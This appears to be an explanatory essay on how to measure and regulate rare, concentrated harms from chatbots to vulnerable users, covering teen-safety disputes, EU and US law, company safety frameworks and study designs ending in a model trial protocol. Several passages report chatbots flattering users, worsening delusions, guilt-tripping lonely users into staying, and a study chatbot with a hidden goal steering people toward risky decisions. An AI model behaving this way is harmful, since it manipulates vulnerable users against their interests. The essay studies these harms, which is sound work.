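OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them unprepared for a technology that will shape their lives. Nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average and that under 2% use it for more than three hours without a break.

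On the same day, the children's media organisation Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute's testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert reached the parents. The institute wants OpenAI to stop marketing the product to teenagers and keep them off ChatGPT until it is safe.

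OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered an alert.

Both sides could be right about the facts. OpenAI's figures describe a typical teenager and provide very little information about one in crisis. Some teenagers could be heavy users even if the average is 15 minutes. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average. The institute tested the situation that matters most for a suicidal teenager, but its testers wrote the prompts, so the results don't show how often real teenagers are in that situation. The failures it found are a strong reason to fix the alerts but a weaker reason to keep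 every teenager off ChatGPT, since that would also remove the benefits for those who use it for homework.

Chatbots may help some suicidal people and harm others. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* points out that suicidal people often struggle to get support in time. Suicidal thoughts are also associated with feeling like a burden on others, and someone who feels that way might tell a chatbot things that he would keep from his family. Suppose, using invented rates, that each week a chatbot makes things seriously worse for 1 in 1,000 of the 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning, and keeps 1 in 100 of them from attempting suicide. It would seriously harm 1,350 people and help 13,500. If the company ended every conversation that mentioned suicide, it would prevent the harm but lose the much larger benefit. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would be the same if the two rates were swapped,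 because it measures how many users show these signs, not how the chatbot affects them.

People who share Scanlon's view can object that the people helped are not the people harmed, so a benefit to one doesn't compensate another. That objection is weaker here than in the transmitter room, because preventing a suicide attempt matters as much as not causing one. It is much stronger when the benefit is entertainment or a slightly more pleasant tone.

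### Paternalism and alarm

Adults often like the conversations that worry researchers, so restricting those conversations for users' own good could be paternalistic. Anthropic's researchers found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. They suggest this could show a conflict between what people want now and what is good for them in the long run, but accept that some people may simply want to defer to an AI. They also warn that an assistant that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering that user, however good its intentions.

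This objection works well against measures that take something away from adults who understand what they're choosing. An adult with a history of depression who enjoys a flattering companion chatbot has a reasonable complaint if a company closes her account because of her diagnosis. If an automated detector decides who is vulnerable, some of the people it restricts will not be, like the three in seven who were false alarms in the example above.

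The paternalism objection works less well against rules on manipulation itself. Manipulation weakens a person's ability to choose, so preventing it protects the freedom that critics of paternalism care about. A company can stop its chatbot from making lonely users feel guilty about leaving without restricting those users. The objection also has less force for children and people with severe dementia, because others already make many decisions for them.

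Small rates can also mislead, depending on how people present them. The Australian Psychological Society reported OpenAI's 0.15% as 1.2 million people a week, based on 800 million users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that millions of people send messages each week that suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". All three accurately describe the same estimates, but the large numbers can make it sound as if ChatGPT had put a million people in danger, while "extremely rare" can make it sound as if hardly anyone needs help.

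Alarm can do damage if it scares people away from something that would have helped them, as critics of the antidepressant warnings argue. But a company that keeps quiet about rare harms to avoid alarm leaves the few people at risk without a warning. Publishing the rate, the number of people and the best comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots would be better than publishing any one of these alone.

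### Which standard the law uses

European law contains both standards, as do early American laws on companion chatbots:

| Rule | Whose reaction or harm matters | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on unfair commercial practices (2005), general test | The average consumer | Likely to distort a commercial decision |
| The same directive, for foreseeably vulnerable groups | The average member of the group | The same |
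| EU AI Act, Article 5 (in force since February 2025) | Any person or group | Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely |
| New York's law on AI companions (November 2025) | All users, and anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts | No harm required |
| California's law on companion chatbots (January 2026) | A reasonable person, known minors, and anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts | No harm required, though a user must have suffered an injury to sue |

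The average consumer in the EU directive is someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". This is an idealised person, and courts don't need to find out how real consumers react on average. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair this person's decisions, which makes the standard somewhat less demanding of consumers.

A stricter test applies when a company could reasonably foresee that a practice will mainly affect a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. Courts then ask how the average member of that group would react. Like a conditional average effect, this test can hide severe harm to a few members of the group. The directive covers only commercial decisions, but under the European Commission's guidance these include a decision to keep using an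 online service. A chatbot that pressures users not to log off might therefore fall under the directive even if it sells nothing.

Article 5 of the AI Act comes closer to a worst-affected standard. It prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Significant harm to one person can be enough, so a company couldn't defend itself by pointing to a small average effect. Under the Act's preamble, harm may build up over time, and the company need not have intended it.

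Requiring significant harm excludes the harms that the average captures best. For example, a system that wasted $10 of everyone's money would probably not significantly harm anybody. Akbulut and colleagues chose a lower threshold for their experiments, partly to detect a wider range of harms.

It is also unclear how "reasonably likely" applies to rare harm. If a manipulative chatbot seriously harms 1 in 100,000 people, any particular user is very unlikely to be seriously harmed, but with 100 million users, someone almost certainly will be. Such a system might be legal until the harm occurred if likelihood is judged for each user, but it would be illegal from the start if likelihood is judged across all users. Judging across all users fits better with a law that regulates products before they reach the market, but judging for each user is closer to how people ordinarily use the word "likely".

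The American laws avoid this problem by requiring safeguards whether or not anyone can prove harm. New York and California both require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. New York also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to remind known minors every three hours that it isn't human and suggest that they take a break.

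There is little evidence that such reminders work. OpenAI reported that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, we can't tell how many would have stopped anyway. If under 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours without a break, a reminder at that point reaches only a small group of heavy users, and it would miss someone who has a harmful twenty-minute conversation every night.

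California also requires operators to report annually, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. This number will have the same weakness as OpenAI's rates. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at noticing distress, or that more people use the product.

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2025, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. That is almost a pure worst-case standard, since any chatbot that generates its own text could conceivably produce such a reply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because its restrictions were so broad that they might lead to a total ban for minors, which would deny them the chatbots' benefits.

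### Company thresholds

In their published safety frameworks, leading AI companies state which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. The manipulation thresholds in these frameworks are mostly about scale.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* for models with manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts, with expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2026) describes this threshold as exploratory in the current version of the framework, from April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, notes that harmful manipulation comes under misuse.

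Expected harm at severe scale is roughly the number of users times the rate of harm times its severity, so in principle either many small harms or a few thousand terrible ones could reach that scale. But the threshold covers misuse, which implies that somebody is using the model to manipulate people. A chatbot that worsens some users' delusions by being too agreeable would not meet it, even if it harmed more people than a deliberate campaign.

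OpenAI went further and removed persuasion from its main framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the aim as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was that persuasion risks don't meet the criteria for inclusion and that many of them need solutions at the level of society. Mowshowitz found this unpersuasive. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach and no longer treating persuasion as a core risk.

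The definition leaves out most concentrated harm. If a chatbot contributed to 200 suicides a year, that would be a disaster by any ordinary standard, but far below the threshold of thousands of deaths. The framework also includes only risks whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy, so a dependence that develops over months is hard to include.

Another OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does have risk tiers for harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to assess the same four risks. The code describes harmful manipulation as the distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, which leaves out the manipulation of an individual such as a lonely teenager.

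OpenAI handles harm to individual users separately, in the routine safety tests it runs on new models. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to these tests. The tests use conversations that are likely to go wrong, because a random sample would contain too few of them. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 model responded as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Testing these worst cases is useful for comparing models, but estimating how many people the other 9% of responses would harm requires knowing how often such conversations occur and how bad replies affect users.

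## What kinds of study could measure concentrated harm without causing it?

To measure the effect of bad chatbot replies on vulnerable users, researchers have to study those users. They can do this without making anyone worse off, either by running experiments that add little or no risk to what people already face, or by analysing what happens to people who use chatbots anyway. Each design misses something, so a reliable estimate of concentrated harm will probably require combining several.

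### Enriched samples

In the earlier example, a chatbot moved 1% of people by 10 points more than everyone else. Researchers who recruit at random need about 19,800 participants to detect this difference. If they seek out members of the group until it makes up half of the sample, they need only 784. This enriched sample lets them estimate the effect within the group and how it differs from the effect on other people. If they know the group's real share of users, they can also reweight the results to estimate the overall average effect.

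Studying only the vulnerable group reduces the number of conversations needed, but researchers still have to screen about 39,200 people to find 392 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. This is feasible if screening takes only a minute or two. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users for their two-week trial, which had 625 participants.

Screening errors are a more serious problem. Suppose a questionnaire picks out 90% of the group but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Of every 10,000 people screened, it would flag 90 members of the group and 495 others, so only about 15% of the "vulnerable" half of the sample would belong to the group. The 10-point difference would then look like about 1.5 points. A longer assessment of everyone flagged, such as an interview with a clinician, would remove most of these false alarms.

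Recruiting by a trait related to risk reduces the required sample size only modestly. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot that screened two groups of adults for suicide risk. In the general population group, 13% of 624 people screened positive, as did 20.5% of 650 people recruited because they had clinical symptoms. By the power formula, this difference would reduce the number of participants needed to compare people at risk with everyone else from about 1,730 to 1,200. To bring the share of participants at risk close to half, researchers would have to recruit by suicide risk itself.

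An ethics board would ask why the study needs vulnerable people, which is easy to answer if the study is about them. It would also ask who will respond if a participant is in danger and what participants will experience. The last question matters most, because enriching the sample with vulnerable people determines who takes part but not what happens to them.

### Trials that lower risk

Researchers can randomly assign some chatbot users to a safer version, or to less use, while the others carry on as before. The difference between the groups shows how much harm the change prevents. Mehta and colleagues object on ethical grounds to giving people prone to delusions a flattering chatbot. This objection is weaker if participants already use one and the trial gives half of them a more critical version. An ethics board would still want researchers to monitor the people who keep the original, and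 to offer them the safer version afterwards if it works.

The largest experiments of this kind are on social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 US election. A randomly chosen 27% stayed off for six weeks, and the rest, the control group, for one. Because the control group also deactivated, expectations were less likely to differ between the groups.

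On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, people who stayed off Facebook for longer improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the control group, and people who stayed off Instagram for longer improved by 0.041. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Earlier experiments had not detected these differences, probably because the largest had about a twentieth as many participants. But Allcott and colleagues did not plan these comparisons in advance, so another study should test them.

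By comparison, Zhao and colleagues designed their ChatGPT trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found on loneliness. The trial was much too small to compare rare groups of users.

Like the ChatGPT trial, the Facebook and Instagram experiments include only people willing to stop for the payment offered, in this case $25 a week. They also measure the effect of replacing one activity with another, since people who gave up Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps. Similarly, a lonely person who loses one companion chatbot might open another.

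Trials of reduced use can include children. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), a public registry entry, describes a plan to enrol 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, from September 2026. For six weeks, an app will limit some pupils to an hour of social media a day and block it at night, while the other pupils' app will only record their use. The main outcome is anxiety. Born in Bradford, the research programme running the trial, says it is especially interested in pupils who already have symptoms of anxiety. The trial has no specific exclusion criteria, and an ethics committee has approved it.

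The researchers will randomise whole year groups, which makes it less likely that a restricted pupil is the only one missing from a group chat. This makes the results less precise, because pupils in the same year group tend to resemble each other. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lay between year groups, 4,500 pupils in 36 groups would give about as much information as 1,300 pupils randomised individually.

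Less use isn't always safer. The registry entry lists risks that include loss of social support and bullying of pupils who miss social events. Cutting off a suicidal person whose main company is a chatbot could be dangerous, so giving them a safer version would be better in a trial with such people. These trials also can't measure harm that outlasts the exposure. Someone whom a chatbot has convinced of a delusion may still believe it after losing access to the chatbot.

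### Staged trials

When researchers don't know whether a chatbot is safe for a group, they can start with a few people under close supervision and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Each stage without serious harm lowers the upper limit on its estimated rate. If 100 people take part and none has a serious event, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3%, by the rule of three.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes an early stage of testing. A chatbot called AMIE interviewed 100 patients at a clinic and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live, ready to stop it if it met safety criteria set in advance. The study excluded people whose main complaint was their mental health, so a later stage would have to include them before anyone could draw conclusions about distressed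 users.

Before their two-week trial of the Woebot chatbot, Campellone and colleagues had staff play 42 invented users to look for failures of the safety rules. During the trial, a filter stopped messages that suggested a risk of harm from reaching the language model and offered the user helplines. No serious adverse events occurred, but only 81 people used the generative version, so the true rate could have been as high as 3.7%.

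The decision to move to the next stage can be made by a monitoring board, which reviews safety data during a trial and can recommend stopping it. *Project Safe Guard–Trauma*, a trial of advice on safe gun storage for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, has a board of four experts that meets after the first 20 to 30 participants have enrolled and then every six months.

Stopping rules need to suit the size of the trial. *A virtual-reality based intervention on thoughts of the future self*, a plan for a small trial of a treatment for suicidal thoughts, includes a pause after two serious adverse events in a row, whether or not the treatment seems responsible. This is sensible for a pilot study. But if a larger trial enrolled 200 very ill people, each with a 1% chance of a serious event for unrelated reasons, the chance of at least two events would be about 60%. A rule of pausing after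 any two would therefore often interrupt a harmless trial. In larger trials, monitoring boards need to compare the numbers of events in the treatment and control groups.

Software also changes faster than drugs. The trial plan *Development and validation of a voice-based conversational artificial intelligence coaching agent*, for a system that coaches anxious athletes, requires researchers to freeze the software before they randomise anyone. Otherwise, participants in the same trial might use different versions of it. But a company may have replaced the model by the time a staged trial ends.

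Many researchers don't yet record harm well enough to do these kinds of study. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that systematic monitoring of adverse events was rare.

### Mild manipulation with harmless stakes

Some questions, such as whether lonely people are more susceptible to guilt, can't be studied without actually manipulating people. Researchers can limit the danger by keeping the conversation brief and the stakes trivial, and by explaining the study fully at the end. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 American adults asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants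 saw labels that identified its manipulative replies and explained each tactic. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people who saw no labels.

Smith and colleagues told participants about the hidden goal at the end and asked them to judge the advice again. But they did not repeat the original belief rating after debriefing, so they can't show that the shift in belief disappeared. A study of vulnerable people should repeat the rating right after debriefing and again a week later, and contact anyone who still holds the false belief.

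An ethics board reviewing a study that deceives participants and then debriefs them would ask whether the deception is necessary and whether every participant can understand and remember the debriefing. Most lonely or mildly depressed adults can, but many people with dementia can't, so the design is unsuitable for them unless the topic is so trivial that a lasting false belief would do no harm. The design also measures susceptibility better than harm.

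### Pooling data across experiments

Persuasion researchers could learn about small groups without running new experiments on them if every study asked the same few questions about loneliness, distress and memory before the conversation. Suppose 20 teams each recruit 2,000 people, 1% of whom are severely lonely. In a single experiment, the estimated difference between severely lonely people and everyone else has a standard error of about 11 points, so researchers would usually miss a true difference of 10 points. Pooling all 20 experiments reduces the standard error to about 2.5 points, and researchers would almost certainly detect the difference.

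Researchers combining several experiments would have to compare lonely people with others within each experiment and then average the differences. If they simply merged the data, an experiment with an unusually persuasive chatbot and many lonely participants could make loneliness look important when it isn't. The experiments also need to measure similar outcomes. Smith and colleagues took their belief statements and rating scales from an earlier study, so researchers could combine the two fairly easily.

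Privacy would be an ethics board's main concern, because a few unusual traits can identify a person even without a name. The researchers in Bradford plan to delete identifiers early and share data only with people who have an approved analysis plan. Pooling also can't add people whom all the original experiments left out.

### Randomised and staggered rollouts

Companies often change their chatbots, and they could introduce a new safeguard to a random half of users a month before the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how the safeguard affects all users, including people with psychosis and others who would never join a trial. The same method would also show whether OpenAI's break reminders get teenagers to take a break.

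Only companies have enough users to detect changes in very rare events this way. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a safeguard reduced this by a fifth, detecting the reduction with 80% power would take about 500,000 users in each half. The total of one million is roughly 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

Choosing what to count is difficult, because the rate would also fall if the safeguard merely discouraged people from mentioning their symptoms. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes that companies track specific risky behaviours by the chatbot, because harm depends on the user and may build up over long conversations. Tracking these behaviours would show whether a safeguard improved the chatbot's replies, but to find out whether it improved people's lives, a company would have to survey a random sample of users or, with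 their consent, link their accounts to medical records.

An ethics board would ask whether it is fair to delay a safeguard for half the users. The delay is hard to defend if the company is confident that the safeguard works and could launch it for everyone at once. If the company is unsure, or would introduce the safeguard gradually anyway, choosing who goes first by lottery leaves nobody worse off.

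Outsiders also need assurance that a company won't suppress bad results. Under Meta's agreement with the academics on the deactivation study, the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block publication.

Researchers can sometimes learn from a product's gradual launch even when nobody randomised it. Allcott and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, in which Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Such studies are reliable only if the places that got the product early did not differ from the others in ways that also affect mental health trends.

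Public data offer a weaker substitute. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who had taken up companion chatbots with similar users who had not, and compared how the two groups' language changed. Matching can account only for traits that appear in the data. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates were off from their experimental results in unpredictable directions.

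### Comparing people with themselves

The Dutch studies of teenagers and social media compared each person's answers at different moments. A self-controlled case series applies the same idea to rare events. Researchers take only people who had the event, and compare each person's periods of exposure with the same person's other periods. The result is a rate ratio:

rate ratio = (events ÷ days, during exposure) / (events ÷ days, at other times)

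Suppose 200 people each had one psychiatric emergency and one 30-day spell of heavy chatbot use in the same year. If 30 of the emergencies happened during the heavy spells, the rate was 30 per 6,000 days, compared with 170 per 67,000 days during the rest of the year. The rate ratio is about 2, so emergencies were about twice as common during heavy use.

Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Core Concepts*, explain that this method works best for brief exposures and sudden events with a known date. Researchers have used it to study a rare nerve disorder after COVID-19 vaccination. It suits some chatbot harms, such as a suicide attempt after a week of unusually long conversations. It works badly for delusions that develop over months, and for people who use a chatbot for the same two hours every night, because they have no comparison period.

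A cause that changes over time, such as the start of a manic episode, could still produce both the heavy chatbot use and the emergency. If the person dies, there is no later period to observe, so researchers can instead use a case-crossover design, which compares the days just before the event with earlier periods only. But chatbot use has been growing quickly, so people are more likely to be using one just before the event than in earlier periods, which would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the same trend in similar people who didn't have the event.

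The assumptions of self-controlled designs are easy to break. The review *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* found that only about six in ten published studies of medicines using these designs met all of them.

Since these studies don't expose anyone to anything, an ethics board would mostly ask about consent and privacy. Boards sometimes waive consent for research on existing medical records, as Vanderbilt's did for Bergson and colleagues, but they would probably be stricter about private conversations. Asking people to donate their records is feasible. In the follow-up to Zhao and colleagues' study, 326 of 442 participants shared data on when and how much they had used ChatGPT.

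### Case-control studies in clinics

Studies of very rare harms are more efficient if they start with people who have already been harmed. In a case-control study, researchers compare the past exposure of people who have a condition with that of similar people who don't. Suppose 60 of 200 patients with a first psychotic episode had used a chatbot heavily in the previous three months, compared with 30 of 200 people of the same age and sex from the same area. The odds of heavy use are 60/140 among patients and 30/170 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.4. Because first episodes are rare, this is close to heavy users' risk of a first episode divided by everyone else's.

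The Vanderbilt study came close to this design, but everyone in it had a psychotic disorder. Bergson and colleagues could compare kinds of chatbot use among patients, so they couldn't estimate whether chatbot users are more likely to develop psychosis. They recommend that clinicians routinely ask about AI use, which would give later studies comparable records.

A case-control study can include people who are much too ill for a trial. An ethics board would want researchers to wait until patients are well enough to consent, or to follow the rules for people who can't. Families looking for an explanation may recall chatbot use that healthy people forget, so researchers should use chat logs where they can. Early symptoms may also have led the patient to use the chatbot. For researchers who already have a database of medical histories, *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective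 database studies* recommends designs that deal better with differences between people, such as the self-controlled case series. A clinic that collects new data on chatbots may not have that option, because most medical records don't contain dates of chatbot use.

### Reports of adverse events

Drug regulators also collect doctors' and patients' reports of suspected side effects. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI. Anyone could report a harm, including relatives of someone with dementia, and researchers would not have to expose anybody to possible harm.

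*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey responses about chatbot harm, which give an idea of what the reports might contain. About 45% suggested a first episode of mental illness, and 32% mentioned earlier mental illness. The rate of reported isolation differed by 54 percentage points between people describing their own experience and people describing someone else's. A reporting scheme should therefore record whose experience each report describes and keep the two kinds separate.

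Like published case reports, these reports can't give a rate of harm, but they can reveal a pattern that deserves a proper study. Suppose 40 of 100 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 50 of 500 reports about all other chatbots. That would be a good reason to investigate the first chatbot, unless a news story had just prompted its users to report delusions.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends specifying exactly which rate to measure. Its example is how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in conversations where Americans seek support about it in a given year. Only companies can count all such conversations. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of adverse events with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, since those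 might reveal early warning signs.

### A model protocol for lonely adults

The hypothetical protocol below would test whether a companion chatbot's ordinary behaviour harms severely lonely adults more than other users. It combines an enriched sample, a safer version of the chatbot and a monitoring board.

| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | Adults who have used the chatbot for at least 30 minutes a day for the past month. Half score in the loneliest tenth of users on a standard questionnaire, and half score below the median. |
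| Groups | Half of each set, chosen at random, keep the usual version. The others get one that doesn't pressure them to stay, flatters less and encourages contact with other people. The company freezes both versions. |
| Length | Eight weeks, with a follow-up eight weeks later |
| Measured at the start | Loneliness, depression, suicidal thoughts, close friends and relatives, age, diagnoses, length of chatbot use |
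| Main outcome | Loneliness at eight weeks |
| Other outcomes | Share of people whose loneliness worsens by at least half a standard deviation, time spent with others, money spent on the app, serious events |
| Safety | Weekly questions about suicidal thoughts, with a clinician on call |

The protocol doesn't automatically exclude people with suicidal thoughts. As in the plan for the athletes' trial, a psychiatrist reviews anyone who reports such thoughts and either enrols them with extra monitoring or refers them to care.

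The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the safer version's effect on lonely people and its effect on others. If lonely people make up half of the sample, 80% power requires (2.8 × 4 / 0.2)², or 3,136 people. If loneliness at the start has a correlation of 0.7 with loneliness at the end, adjusting for it multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.7², which gives about 1,600. If a quarter of participants drop out, the researchers must enrol about 2,130. Testing only whether the safer version helps lonely people, with an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and the same adjustment, would require 400 lonely people to finish the study.

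A monitoring board of four people would include a psychiatrist and a statistician. It would meet after the first 30 participants and then every month. The trial would pause in either of two situations:

- Clinicians judge that a chatbot's messages probably contributed to a suicide attempt, a death or a psychiatric admission.
- The first five serious events all occur among users of the same version. If the versions were equally safe, the chance of this would be 1 in 16.

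If the usual version turned out to be the dangerous one, the board would move everyone to the safer version instead of simply ending the trial.

This protocol would miss harms that both versions cause, because every participant uses a chatbot. It would also miss very rare harms. If none of the 400 or so lonely people who finished on the usual version had a serious event, the true rate could still be about 0.75%, or 7,500 per million such users. Detecting anything much rarer would take a company rollout, a clinic study or a reporting scheme.
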